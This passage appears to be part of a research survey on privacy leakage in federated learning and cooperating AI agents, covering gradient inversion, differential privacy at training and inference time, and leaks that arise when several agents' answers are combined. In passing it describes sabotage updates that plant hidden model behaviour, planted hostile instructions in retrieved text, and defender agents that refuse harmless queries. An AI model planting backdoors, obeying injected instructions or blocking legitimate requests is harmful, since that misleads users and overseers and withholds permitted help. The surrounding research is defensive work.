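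Even an honest, fairly large group may not prevent leaks. In Shrikanth and colleagues' experiments, the attacker is an ordinary participant that sees only successive versions of the shared model. It works out the average update, subtracts its own share, and looks for sentences whose gradients fit what is left. It then subtracts the gradient of each sentence it confirms, which makes the remaining ones easier to find. In the Pythia test in the table, the first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences and seven more passes recovered another 49. Secure aggregation would not have stopped this, since the attack never uses another participant's individual update.

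Secure aggregation also makes sabotage harder to catch. A participant can send an update that plants a hidden behaviour in the model, and the server cannot inspect that update because it sees only the combined updates. Kale suggests cryptographic proofs that an update stays within a size limit, but a small update can still be malicious.

### Where to add the noise

Differential privacy (DP) limits what the sum of participants' updates reveals. As in DP-SGD, participants clip their updates before anyone adds noise. The noise protects against different parties depending on who adds it.

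| Who adds the noise | Who sees values without it | Protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Each participant, to its own update (local DP) | Nobody else | The server, other participants and users of the model |
| The server, to the sum (central DP) | The server | Other participants and users of the model |
| Each participant adds a small share, under secure aggregation (distributed DP) | Nobody, unless participants collude | As for local DP, but less if participants collude |

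Distributed DP needs far less total noise than local DP. Suppose 25 participants want their sum to carry Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2. Variances add, so each participant needs to contribute noise with a standard deviation of only 0.4, because 25 × 0.4² = 2². Collusion is the weak point, because the other 24 can pool what they know and remove their own noise, leaving only the last participant's noise to protect its update. Kale is right that the colluders still see a noisy answer, but the noise has only one-fifth of the standard deviation the guarantee relies on.

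Clipping alone gives no protection against these attacks. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered the same 100 sentences with and without it. This is expected from the division example, where multiplying both gradients by the same factor doesn't change the result.

Results from tests with noise seem to conflict. Shrikanth and colleagues' attack recovered no exact sentences at any noise level they tried. In Kalikman and colleagues' tests, DAGER also collapsed at the smallest noise level. But Kalikman and colleagues' own attack, which searches for approximate matches, still scored 71 on single passages at the highest noise level, and 19 with eight passages. An attack may therefore fail under noise only because it is brittle.

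Kalikman and colleagues attacked updates with noise of up to 0.001 per weight, but their own training test showed little loss of accuracy until the noise passed 0.01. The model could apparently have tolerated ten times more noise than they used against the attack, so their results don't rule out noise as a defence. None of these noise tests included a calculation of ε, so they don't show how well the attacks would work against a formal privacy guarantee. Chen and colleagues found DP a better defence than deleting parts of the update, but thought it damaged the model too much for real use.

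Kale's worked example shows the trade-off involved in a formal guarantee. The guarantee protects each organisation as a whole, 25 of 250 organisations take part in each of 100 rounds, and δ is one in a million.

| Noise per weight, as a multiple of the clipping bound | Total ε |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 4.4 |
| 2.0 | 2.9 |

With a clipping bound of 1, the sum of the 25 updates has a length of at most 25. Noise of 2 on each of a million adapter weights has a length of about 2,000. Over many rounds, the noise partly cancels while useful changes tend to reinforce one another, but Kale accepts that the resulting model may be poor if the updates are large.

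A LoRA update is the product of two matrices, so averaging each factor separately doesn't generally give the average of the participants' updates. If one participant's factors are 2 and 3 and another's are 4 and 1, their products, 6 and 4, average 5, but the averaged factors, 3 and 2, multiply to 6. Adding noise to both factors makes the error worse. Freezing one factor and training only the other avoids the problem.

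The clinic, the hospital and the insurer could hardly hide one organisation's contribution in a sum of only three. They could protect individual patients by each running DP-SGD on their own records, but the privacy losses would still add up under composition. If each guarantees ε = 1 over the whole of training, a patient with records at all three has a combined bound of ε = 3.

### Groups that share a member

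Information can pass between organisations that refuse to train together if they share a training partner. Suppose the clinic and the hospital train one model together, and the hospital and the insurer train another. *Controlled privacy leakage propagation throughout overlapping grouped learning* (Kiani, Boenisch and Draper, 2024) analyses this arrangement. At regular intervals, a member of several groups averages those groups' models and starts its next training from the average. The hospital's update in the second group then depends partly on the clinic's contribution to the first, so the insurer receives information about the clinic's data.

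Kiani and colleagues prove two limits on this flow. Information can pass between groups only when a member of both blends the two groups' models, so it takes time to spread. It also gets weaker, because each group's server adds noise to the updates before passing on the result. The privacy bound therefore differs for each pair of participants, and is stronger for pairs that are further apart.

The proofs assume that membership is fixed and that each group's server is trustworthy. Trusting the server is a strong assumption because it sees the updates before it adds noise. An agent that deals with several organisations is also a shared member, but its next message can pass on what it has learned with no noise added.

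### What agents share when they learn together

An agent's skill depends on more than its weights, so researchers have begun to apply the federated approach to prompts, notes and other material. *Federated Agent Optimization* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and how each kind of material can leak.

| What agents share | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Adapter weights | Training text, through gradient inversion |
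| Prompts | Private cases quoted as examples |
| Lessons from past tasks | Private details quoted in the lesson |
| Knowledge about tools | The structure of internal systems, and what the agent sent to them |
| Models or scores that judge an agent's work | Outcomes of individual cases |
| Rules and skills | How the organisation runs its business |

*Fed-SE* (2025) takes the first approach, which is closest to ordinary FL. Each agent trains an adapter on records of tasks it completed successfully, and a server combines the adapters. The attacks on adapters and the defences against them are therefore relevant, but the training records are richer than usual. Kale notes that an agent's records can include tool passwords, retrieved documents and customers' files, and advises removing whatever the training does not need and not relying on the model being trained to decide what is safe to expose.

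Sharing text is riskier than sharing weight updates in one respect, because anyone can read a written lesson, while an attacker has to invert a weight update. The clinic's agent might usefully tell others that a certain insurer rejects knee replacements unless the request includes physiotherapy notes. It might equally write that the insurer rejected a request for a 61-year-old teacher whose depression had interrupted her physiotherapy. Files of shared skills are only 0.1 to 0.3 megabytes, compared with about 76 for adapters, but they can still hold many patients' histories.

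The standard defences also fit text badly. Secure aggregation works on numbers that can be added up, such as how often a tool succeeded, but merging written lessons usually takes a language model that reads them all. Yang and colleagues report that the methods that share text or rules keep the raw task records local but apply no formal privacy mechanism, although two of them test their uploads for leaks.

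Yang and colleagues also suggest sharing a lesson only if enough local cases support it, which should screen out many one-off stories. This does not provide DP, though, because with a fixed threshold of ten, adding a tenth case changes the probability of sharing the lesson from zero to one. The agent could also still illustrate a common pattern with one patient's details.

*Typed Federated Artifacts for the Agentic Web* (2026) replaces free text with structured records of which tools suit which requests. These records limit what information can get through, as long as no field accepts free text.

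### Training together and working together

Kale's paper is an Internet-Draft from July 2026, a working document that one person submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. It is not a standard and expires in January 2027. Its architecture separates the learning layer from agent communication. The learning layer covers who may join a round, how much noise the updates carry and when the privacy budget runs out. Protocols such as A2A handle finding other agents and exchanging messages with them. The clinic's request to the insurer is agent communication, so Kale's rules on clipping, noise and group size have no effect on it.

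*Privacy-Enhancing Paradigms within Federated Multi-Agent Systems* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It describes FL as aiming to train a shared model, passing information through model updates and protecting the training data. In what it calls "federated multi-agent systems", agents aim to finish a task in real time and pass information through conversation, so the system has to protect that information throughout the conversation.

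The paper proposes EPEAgents, which filters data at run time. The other agents first describe their roles to a privacy agent that runs on a trusted server. The privacy agent compares each field of a user's profile with those roles and forwards only the fields that match. It also filters the agents' intermediate answers before passing them on. If an agent needs something the filter withheld, such as a home address for delivering medicine, a trusted third party can ask the user for permission.

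Shi and colleagues tested the filter on 25 synthetic profiles, with three agents giving financial advice and three giving medical advice. The privacy score is the share of questions that an agent correctly refused because it had no right to the information. With OpenAI's o1 model and multiple-choice questions about finance, the filter raised the privacy score from 16% to 98%, and accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 95% to 97%. When the weaker Gemini 1.5 did the filtering and o1 ran the other agents, the privacy score was 59%.

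The improvement is large, but the test is narrow. A language model decided which agent was entitled to which field, and real patients might disagree with its decisions. A sample prompt for one of the medical agents also tells it to refuse whenever the information is insufficient, so an agent that never received a field would score the point just by following that instruction. The score shows that the filter withheld many of the right fields, but it does not measure what an agent could infer from the fields it received.

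EPEAgents also lacks the main advantage of FL, keeping data local. Its server holds the complete user profile and the combined memory of all the agents. To use it, the clinic, the hospital and the insurer would need an operator they all trusted with that data.

FL cannot take the place of such a filter, as a comparison with ordinary training makes plain. If each participant computes one gradient on all its records per round, the weighted average of those gradients is exactly the gradient on the pooled records:

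Σ (*n*_k/*n*) *g*_k = (1/*n*) Σ *g*_i,

where *g*_k is participant *k*'s average gradient and *g*_i is the gradient for record *i*. Starting from the same weights, federated and centralised training then produce the same model. Given the same patient's file, the clinic's agent would be just as likely to tell the insurer about the depression whichever way the organisations had trained it. With several local steps per round the two models would differ somewhat, but nothing in the averaging would make the federated one more discreet. FL governs where the training records sit while the model learns, and it places no limit on what the agent later writes in a message.

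## Can the messages between agents be made differentially private?

To limit what a message reveals about an agent's context, the agent has to generate the message with some randomness. DP inference means generating text so that the output satisfies differential privacy with respect to private material in the context, such as a retrieved record, a whole document, or a marked span of text like a drug name. Several methods do this, but they can offer little protection when the recipient needs exact facts about one person.

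### Sampling is already random

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws a token at random, adds it to the text and starts again. If ℓ(*w*) is the logit of token *w*, the probability of drawing *w* is

Pr(*w*) = e^(ℓ(*w*)/*T*) / Σ e^(ℓ(*v*)/*T*),

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. *T* is the temperature, a setting the operator chooses. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, while a temperature near zero makes the model pick the highest-scoring token almost every time.

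Two different contexts can produce the same message by chance, and DP requires them to do so with similar probabilities. Yang and Zhu (2026) derived a bound on the privacy loss in *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents*. The bound applies to neighbouring contexts *c* and *c*′, such as the same database with one record changed, when switching between them changes no logit by more than Δ.

1. The top of the fraction changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/*T*), up or down.
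2. The bottom is a sum of terms that each change by at most that factor, so the sum does too.
3. In the worst case the top rises while the bottom falls, and the token's probability changes by a factor of e^(2Δ/*T*). For one token, then, ε ≤ 2Δ/*T*.
4. A message of *L* tokens is *L* draws in a row. Under basic composition the losses add up, which gives ε ≤ 2Δ*L*/*T*.

With Δ = 1, *T* = 1 and a message of 200 tokens, the bound is ε ≤ 400. That allows the odds to shift by a factor of about 10¹⁷⁴, so it provides no useful guarantee. The actual leak may be far smaller, because every token adds the full 2Δ/*T* to the bound, including the many words like "the" that are about equally likely in both contexts.

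Raising the temperature to 400 would bring the bound down to 1, but the message would be a string of random tokens. Meisenbacher and Matthes (2024), in *Thinking Outside of the Differential Privacy Box*, measured the logits of FLAN-T5-base, a small Google model, and chose a working range 26.7 wide. At a temperature of 400, a token at the top of that range would be only 7% more likely to be chosen than one at the bottom.

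### Why Δ may be large

Yang and Zhu assume a value for Δ rather than measuring it. Some evidence suggests that private text usually changes the logits only a little. In one medical example, *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) found that adding a private note to the context changed more than 95% of the logits by less than about 1. But Δ has to cover the largest change, and the largest changes probably come at the tokens that matter most. Suppose a drug's name has a 95% chance of coming next when the record is in the context and a 0.1% chance when it isn't. At *T* = 1, that change requires Δ to be at least 4.9. Δ will therefore be large for any model that copies reliably from its context.

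One remedy is to clip the logits to a fixed range. *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (Utpala, Hooker and Chen, 2023) does this in DP-Prompt, a method that asks a model to paraphrase a document to hide who wrote it. Clipping every logit to between *b*₁ and *b*₂ keeps Δ at or below *b*₂ − *b*₁, whatever the document contains, so the bound becomes 2*L*(*b*₂ − *b*₁)/*T*. With the FLAN-T5 range, 200 tokens and a temperature of 1, that is about 10,700.

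Utpala and colleagues judged the method by how well attacks succeeded instead of by ε. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased film reviews, an attacker's score at identifying the author fell by 46%, or by 26% if the attacker had trained on paraphrases, and the reviews kept their sentiment. The researchers acknowledge that sending private documents to an outside company's model defeats much of the purpose.

Meisenbacher and Matthes tested DP-Prompt on blog posts with a model that can run locally. At ε = 25 per token, the score of an attacker trained on paraphrases fell from 66 to 3, but perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from 41 to 8,770. At ε = 100 per token, the text was less garbled, with a perplexity of 928, but the attacker scored 53.

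Lowering the temperature improves the text but weakens the privacy guarantee, because 2Δ*L*/*T* grows without limit as *T* approaches zero. At zero temperature the guarantee can fail completely, whatever formula is used to calculate it. The model always picks the top token, so if two neighbouring contexts have different top tokens, a message can be certain in one and impossible in the other, and no finite ε exists. An agent that has to copy a member number correctly needs a low temperature, or logits so far apart that the temperature hardly matters.

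In a small experiment, Yang and Zhu gave GPT-2 two neighbouring databases of security incidents and sampled 250 answers at each of three lengths, up to ten tokens. The measured privacy loss generally fell as the temperature rose. But 250 samples can't reveal probability ratios much above 250 to 1, or an ε of about 5.5, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but gives little evidence of its size. They leave multi-agent systems to future work.

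### DP-Fusion

Much of the waste in Yang and Zhu's bound comes from assuming the worst at every token. Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-FUSION*, instead compare the model's probabilities with and without the private text as it writes, and limit the difference directly. Their method paraphrases a document as follows:

1. A tagger, either a person or a program, marks the private spans and sorts them into groups, such as names, dates and codes.
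2. The software makes a public version of the document with every private span blanked out. For each group it also makes a version that restores only that group.
3. Before each new token, the model reads every version, along with the text written so far, and produces a set of probabilities for each.
4. For each group, the software blends the private probabilities with the public ones. It uses as much of the private version as it can while a standard measure of distance from the public version, the Rényi divergence, stays under a chosen limit.
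5. It averages the blends, draws a token, and repeats the process for the next one.

The divergence limit is tight. Suppose the next word might be "sertraline", an antidepressant, and the model gives it a 1% chance from the public version and a 90% chance from the private one. With a limit of 0.1, the loosest in the main experiments, the blend can give the private version a weight of only 3.6%, so the chance of writing "sertraline" rises from 1% to about 4%.

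That is good protection for a drug the insurer doesn't need to know about, but a member number marked as private would be obscured in the same way. The public version gives each digit a one-in-ten chance of being correct, and the blend raises that to about 20% at the same limit. All nine digits would be correct in about one in two million messages.

### How it compared with redaction

Thareja and colleagues tested DP-Fusion on 100 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, in which human annotators had marked the private details. Qwen 2.5, a seven-billion-parameter model, wrote the paraphrases. The attacker knew the method, the model and the rest of the document, and had to pick the missing names, codes or dates from five candidates. The calculated ε ranged from about 16 to 66. In the table, perplexity measures how well each method's token probabilities fit the original document, and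 a perplexity of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Method | Successful attacks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the full document | 63% | 1.03 |
| DP-Fusion, loosest limit | 29% | 1.43 |
| Paraphrase after simple redaction | 28% | 1.46 |
| DP-Fusion, strictest limit | 26% | 1.46 |
| Guessing | 20% | n/a |

DP-Fusion did far better than DP-Prompt on the same documents. The DP-Prompt setting that produced readable text had an ε above 100,000, and attacks on it succeeded 57% of the time.

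DP-Fusion and redaction performed about equally well. The rates of 26%, 28% and 29% amount to 78, 83 and 88 successes in 300 attempts (100 documents, three kinds of secret), and gaps that small could easily be chance. Redaction also has the stronger formal guarantee for the marked spans. A paraphrase of the redacted text never draws on them, so its ε is zero, apart from any hint in the number of blanks, whereas an ε of 16 allows the odds to shift by a factor of almost nine million. The δ in these tests was 0.001, which is high for a clinic that sends thousands of messages. Attackers still beat guessing after redaction, presumably because of unmarked clues in the text, which DP-Fusion also leaves in place.

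The case for DP-Fusion therefore depends on how much more useful its text is, and the gain was small. At the loosest limit, a language model judge preferred its paraphrases to the redacted ones 56% of the time. Thareja and colleagues argue that the court cases left the method little room to improve on redaction, since only 16% of the characters were private. The gap widened on medical case reports, where 56% of the characters were private. At a much looser limit, the paraphrases were considerably closer to the originals than redacted text was (0.63 against 0.50 on a similarity scale), and attacks on both succeeded equally often, about 12% of the time.

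This reply has two weaknesses. First, the looser limit was 5, and with all the private text in a single group, as in this test, the paper's formula gives an ε of about 10 per token, or 9,000 for a 900-token paraphrase, so the formal guarantee was not what protected those documents. Second, an attacker guessing at random among five candidates would be right 20% of the time, so a success rate of 12% suggests that the attacks worked badly on medical text and that a better attack might have found more.

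### The guarantee depends on the marking

DP-Fusion's guarantee covers only the spans that the tagger marks. The best automatic tagger in the tests missed 3.9% of people's names. If misses were independent, a record with 20 mentions of a name would have a 55% chance of at least one being missed. When Thareja and colleagues used this tagger in place of the human annotations, attacks on DP-Fusion succeeded 38% to 43% of the time. Attacks on redaction succeeded 51% of the time, so DP-Fusion seems less vulnerable to imperfect marking.

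*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) raises the more general problem that language has no natural unit to protect. A guarantee for a whole conversation requires so much noise that it ruins the text, and if only single words are protected, the surrounding words often reveal the secret. The researchers also examined 11 publicly available tools for protecting prompts and found none that used DP.

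The same technique can limit the influence of text an agent receives. Thareja and colleagues planted hostile instructions in one of several retrieved passages and treated that passage as the private group. The model repeated the planted phrase in 51% of undefended trials and in none when the divergence limit was 1 or lower. The defence required the untrusted passage to be identified, and an agent could treat messages from outside organisations as untrusted in the same way. But a message with so little influence can't deliver much useful information either.

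### Averaging over many records

Vinod and colleagues' method, InvisibleInk, gives much better guarantees because it draws on many private texts at once. The model reads each of *B* private texts separately and computes logits for the next token. The software subtracts the public logits, which the model computes without any private text, and clips each difference to between −*C* and *C*. It then averages the differences, adds the average to the public logits, and draws a token. Each private text has weight 1/*B* in the average, so replacing one with a blank moves any logit by at most *C*/*B*.

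They measure the loss with a variant of DP whose parameter is ρ. For a text of *L* tokens,

ρ = *LC*²/(2*B*²*T*²),

and a standard conversion gives ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). With 200 tokens, *C* = 1, *T* = 1 and δ of one in a million, the results are:

| Reference texts, *B* | ρ | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 174 |
| 10 | 1 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.75 |

The method suits synthetic data. Vinod and colleagues used it to write 1,000 artificial hospital discharge summaries at ε = 10. The summaries scored about 71% to 74% for resemblance to real ones with 8 to 16 model runs per token, compared with 69% for summaries written without any private notes. The improvement is modest, but earlier methods needed about eight times as much computing to match it.

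The clinic's agent has one patient's record, so *B* = 1. To reach ε = 1 for a 200-token message, *C* would have to be about 0.013. The record could then change the relative odds of any two tokens by less than 3%. Vinod and colleagues point out that as the privacy budget shrinks, the method falls back to what the public model would have written. They reasonably count this as an advantage over methods that produce gibberish, but the clinic's agent would write a fluent request for approval that had almost nothing to do with the patient.

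Research on DP retrieval, in which an agent looks up documents before answering, similarly relies on combining many inputs. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that privately selects the most frequent keywords from a set of draft responses and adds them to the prompt. Such a method tends to leave out a detail that occurs in only one patient's file. *Private-RAG* (2025) handles repeated questions by tracking each document's privacy loss and stopping before it exceeds the budget. According to *ScoreShield* (2026), researchers have used per-document tracking to answer about 100 queries at a total ε of 10.

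Agents make this accounting harder because a single task can involve many lookups. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) calls tracking a privacy budget across an entire session an open problem.

### Private choices from an agent's memory

*DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution for agents with long-term memory. In the paper's example, a meal-planning app asks a user's agent for advice. The app can't read the agent's memory, but after enough suggestions that suit a diabetic, it can work out the user's diagnosis.

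The system puts a trusted program between the memory and the language model. The program has a fixed public list of "views", which are instructions such as "give advice that keeps blood sugar steady". It scores each view against the memory, picks one at random, favoring high scores, and passes only that view to the model. The model never reads the memory, so its reply is post-processing of the random choice. Each sensitive attribute has a privacy budget, and each choice uses some of the budget for every attribute it might reveal. Once a budget runs out, the program gives a generic view instead. The guarantee covers the whole conversation, even if the app's questions are designed to extract sensitive information.

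Kim and colleagues tested this on pairs of memories that differed only in the sensitive attribute, over 16 turns with a total privacy budget of ε = 2. They trained a classifier to identify which memory in each pair the replies came from. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the model received (Qwen2.5-7B) | Classifier's score | Useful personalisation | Personalisation the memory did not support |
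|---|---|---|---|
| Text from the memory | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| A privately chosen view | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| A generic view every time | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.04 |

This is the most encouraging result for DP at run time, and the user keeps most of the benefit of the memory. One drawback, shown in the last column, is that random choices give some people without diabetes advice meant for diabetics. When Kim and colleagues always chose the highest-scoring view instead, the equivalent of zero temperature, the classifier's score rose to 0.75 and no finite ε applied.

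The guarantee also requires someone to list every memory that could hint at the attribute, which is the marking problem again. And the system works because the app only needs a choice among a few styles of advice, where some errors are tolerable. It wouldn't suit a list of X-ray results, which has to be accurate.

### Adding noise to the numbers in a message

Noise does less damage to numbers than to words. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that sends lab values to an outside service, which uses them to calculate a patient's risk. When the agent drew fresh noise for every request, the error of an attacker's estimate fell by about 70% as the number of requests rose from 1 to 16. The paper's system, RootGuard, adds noise to each basic value once, stores the result, and calculates everything else from the stored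 values. Later answers are therefore post-processing and cause no further privacy loss.

With the same total budget, RootGuard's risk scores were off by 7.8% on average, compared with 20.3% when every answer had its own noise. It put 7.0% of patients in the wrong risk class, compared with 15.7%. These figures are for ε = 0.1, which is not comparable with the other values in this section because it applies to a single step on a scale of 1,000 steps. Two values 100 steps apart have an effective ε of 10. The method therefore hides the difference between similar lab results much better than the difference between a healthy result and an alarming one.

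Some services could work with approximate values. But an insurer deciding whether to pay for an operation will probably want the real ones, and misclassifying 7% of patients would be hard to defend.

Other researchers add noise to the text itself before a model reads it. *DP-MIND* (2026) extends this to contexts of a million tokens by processing noisy chunks one after another and carrying forward a compact memory. The noise is meant to protect a user from the company that runs the model, but the recipient of an agent's message would still need accurate facts.

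### How much privacy an accurate message must give up

The difficulty with exact facts comes from the definition of DP, so even a perfect method would not remove it. Suppose a message must let the recipient identify which of *k* equally likely values is true, such as which of *k* procedures the patient needs. After reading the message, the recipient names the correct value with probability *p*. To keep the algebra short, let *p* be the same for every true value.

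Let S_*i* be the set of messages that lead the recipient to name value *i*. When *i* is the true value, a message from S_*i* arrives with probability *p*. If DP covers the value, then for any other true value *j*,

Pr[S_*i* | *j*] ≥ e^(−ε) · *p*.

So when *j* is true, each of the *k* − 1 wrong answers has a probability of at least e^(−ε) · *p*. Together the wrong answers have probability 1 − *p*, which means that

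1 − *p* ≥ (*k* − 1) · e^(−ε) · *p*,

and rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln(*p*(*k* − 1)/(1 − *p*)).

The same result holds if *p* is an average over the *k* values, and a small δ barely changes the result. No method can beat the bound, because the bound does not depend on how the agent writes. A version of randomised response for *k* values meets the bound exactly. With *k* = 2 and *p* = 75%, the bound is ln 3, the same ε as in the coin-flip survey.

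| What the recipient must identify | *k* | Smallest ε for 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A yes or no | 2 | 2.9 |
| One of ten appointment times | 10 | 5.1 |
| One of 1,000 procedures | 1,000 | 9.9 |
| A nine-digit member number | 1 billion | 23.7 |

The bound also limits how accurate the recipient can be under strong privacy. At ε = 1, the recipient can answer a yes-or-no question correctly at most 73% of the time, and can pick the right procedure out of 1,000 at most 0.3% of the time. Even 95% accuracy would not satisfy a real insurer, since one request in 20 would name the wrong operation.

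### What this means for the clinic

The clinic can't hide the procedure from the insurer and also have the insurer approve it. At any ε large enough to keep the request useful, DP would protect very little. Disclosing the procedure is a permitted flow, but the clinic shouldn't count the procedure among the things DP protects.

The insurer, however, doesn't need to learn anything about the depression. With *k* = 2 and *p* = 50%, the bound is ln 1, or zero, so perfect privacy is possible in principle. If neighbouring contexts differ only in facts the insurer isn't allowed to have, the request can name the procedure exactly and still satisfy DP with a very small ε.

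The clinic can achieve this without any noise by having a program remove the depression from the record before the agent reads it. If the depression appears nowhere else in the agent's memory or tool results, the agent has the same context whether or not the patient has depression. Every possible message then has the same probability in both cases, so ε = 0 for that fact. This holds even for a deterministic agent, so the temperature no longer matters.

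Omitting sensitive text depends on marking it well, just as much as DP-Fusion does, because a drug name left in the record can still point to the patient's depression. Noise doesn't reliably solve this either. Ganesh and colleagues give the example of a DP method that replaces a drug's name with that of a similar drug, which still suggests what the patient is being treated for.

DP inference is more useful when an agent must use private records but the recipient only needs a general answer. If the hospital's agent asks what usually delays recovery after a knee replacement, the clinic's agent could answer from several hundred records with a small ε, because the reply doesn't need to reflect any single patient's history.

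## Do guarantees for each agent add up to a guarantee for the group?

An agent's message can reveal nothing about a secret by itself but reveal it when read alongside another agent's message. Guarantees for single agents add up to a guarantee for the group only under certain conditions, which cooperating agents can easily violate.

### Two messages that reveal nothing separately

Let X be 1 if a patient has been treated for depression and 0 otherwise. The clinic's scheduling agent flips a fair coin, records the result as a bit R, and sends R to both the insurer and the clinic's billing agent. The billing agent sends the insurer the exclusive-or R ⊕ X, which is 0 if R and X match and 1 if they differ.

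The first message is a coin flip that doesn't depend on X. The second is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever X is. Each message on its own therefore satisfies differential privacy (DP) with ε = 0. But an insurer that compares the two messages knows X for certain, because they match if the patient has had no treatment and differ otherwise.

The basic composition theorem, which would give a total of 0 + 0 = 0, doesn't apply here because the two messages share a coin flip. If their randomness were independent, each of the four possible pairs of messages would have probability 1/4. Instead, X determines which two pairs can occur, each with probability 1/2.

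Composition allows one agent to respond to another's message, as long as the response is private for every fixed value of that message. The billing agent fails this test because, when R is fixed at 0, its message is X.

The scheme also works with more agents. Nine agents could each send the insurer a coin flip, and a tenth could send X combined with all nine flips. Any nine of the ten messages reveal nothing about X, so an auditor who checked the agents in groups of up to nine would find no leak. The masks in secure aggregation cancel in the same way.

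This booking system is contrived, but agents can produce something similar by accident. Suppose the clinic's intake agent sends the insurer a list of answers that includes "Question 14: yes". That reveals very little until another agent sends the insurer the blank questionnaire, in which question 14 asks about treatment for depression.

### When the records are related

Independent noise prevents the coin-flip problem, but one person's record can still be evidence about someone else. *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (Kifer and Machanavajjhala, 2011) raised this problem. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) gives an example based on that work, in which Ada and her son Byron both join a differentially private survey about a genetic disease. Byron's answer is also evidence about Ada, so the result draws on two pieces of information about her.

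Correlation between records can greatly weaken a privacy guarantee. Suppose a clinic publishes a noisy count of infected patients with ε = 0.5 per record, and in one household of four, either everyone was infected or no one was. Changing one record can shift the odds by a factor of at most 1.6. But an observer who knows how the infection spreads is comparing four infections in the household with none, and the count can shift those odds by a factor of up to e², or 7.4. If the observer was 50% sure that one member was infected, they could end up 88% sure.

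Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal concluded in *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* that DP implicitly assumes independent records. They tested this on data from Gowalla, a location-sharing social network, and used people's friendships to infer their locations from differentially private answers. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of DP, objected in the comments that DP makes no such assumption. He argued that it protects the data that comes *from* a person but doesn't guarantee protection for everything *about* them. For example, a relative's genome could reveal yours whether or not you took part.

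Mittal replied that this kind of secret is the usual case in social, communication and genetic data, and that designers apply DP without checking whether it covers the secret they care about. Liu also confirmed that an attacker who knows the relationships gains information even at ε = 0. A differentially private answer contains no information about the data at that setting, so this part of the measured leakage must come from the relationships alone, which is a weakness in the experiment.

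Tschantz and colleagues explain the disagreement as a confusion of causation with correlation. If someone changed only Ada's entry in the database, the probability of any output would change by a factor of at most e^ε, however closely her entry resembles Byron's. If someone could change Ada's genes, both entries might change, and the probability could change by a factor of up to e^(2ε). DP limits the effect of changing one entry without assuming that the entries are independent. It limits what an observer can learn about Ada from the output only if the entries are independent or the observer already knows all the others.

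McSherry is right about the definition, but Mittal's concern matters more for agents. A patient with depression wants the condition itself to stay private, and it may show up in the clinic's notes, the hospital's medication list and the insurer's claims. Each organisation can meet the definition for its own record while the three together still reveal the depression.

A stricter definition, such as Kifer and Machanavajjhala's "free-lunch privacy", could cover related records. It applies the DP inequality to any two datasets, including ones that differ in every record. According to *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023), this limits leakage about each entry however the data are related, but the output can hardly be useful. At ε = 1, for example, a published infection count could shift the odds that everyone in a city is infected, rather than no one, by a factor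 of at most about 2.7.

Researchers have proposed definitions between these extremes, and *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025) lists several, including Pufferfish privacy and Bayesian differential privacy. Liu and colleagues' version adds noise according to how strongly the records in each pair depend on each other. The guarantee fails if that dependence is underestimated, though overestimating it is safe. A clinic would struggle to estimate how strongly a drug name, a missed appointment and a change of therapist each indicate depression, especially when the recipient is a language model that has read much of the medical literature.

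### Putting together answers from several agents

Language-model agents that add no noise also leak information when their responses are combined. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* distinguishes this leakage, which needs two or more responses, from ordinary inference, in which one response is enough to deduce a hidden fact.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests this directly with 119 scenarios in which several defending agents each hold one table that looks harmless. For example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another can match them to purchases, and a third holds insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three learns that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, which suggests that he is privately worried about his heart. In other scenarios, combining the tables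 reveals only something harmless, so a defender that refuses every question scores badly.

The researchers compared several instructions for the defenders:

- **Plain reasoning.** The defender thinks step by step about the question, using only its own table.
- **Reasoning about the questioner's aims.** The defender sees the questioner's earlier questions and a description of the risky combination. It works out what the questioner is trying to learn, and refuses if the questions seem to be collecting most of the pieces.
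- **Voting alone.** One defender votes several times on whether to answer, and a single vote against is enough to refuse.
- **Voting together.** The defenders share their histories with the questioner, and any one of them can block the answer.

In the table, the first number in each pair is the share of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed. The second is the share of harmless scenarios in which the questioner succeeded.

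| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| Reasoning about aims | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
| Voting alone | 97% / 57% | 93% / 61% | 81% / 66% |
| Voting together | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

With plain reasoning, Qwen3-32B revealed 69% of the sensitive conclusions and 69% of the harmless ones. For Gemini, both rates were 66%. These defenders apparently didn't distinguish between the two kinds of question, and the attacks that failed (31% and 34%) probably failed for the same ordinary reasons as the harmless requests. GPT-5 did distinguish between the two kinds of question, even without special instructions.

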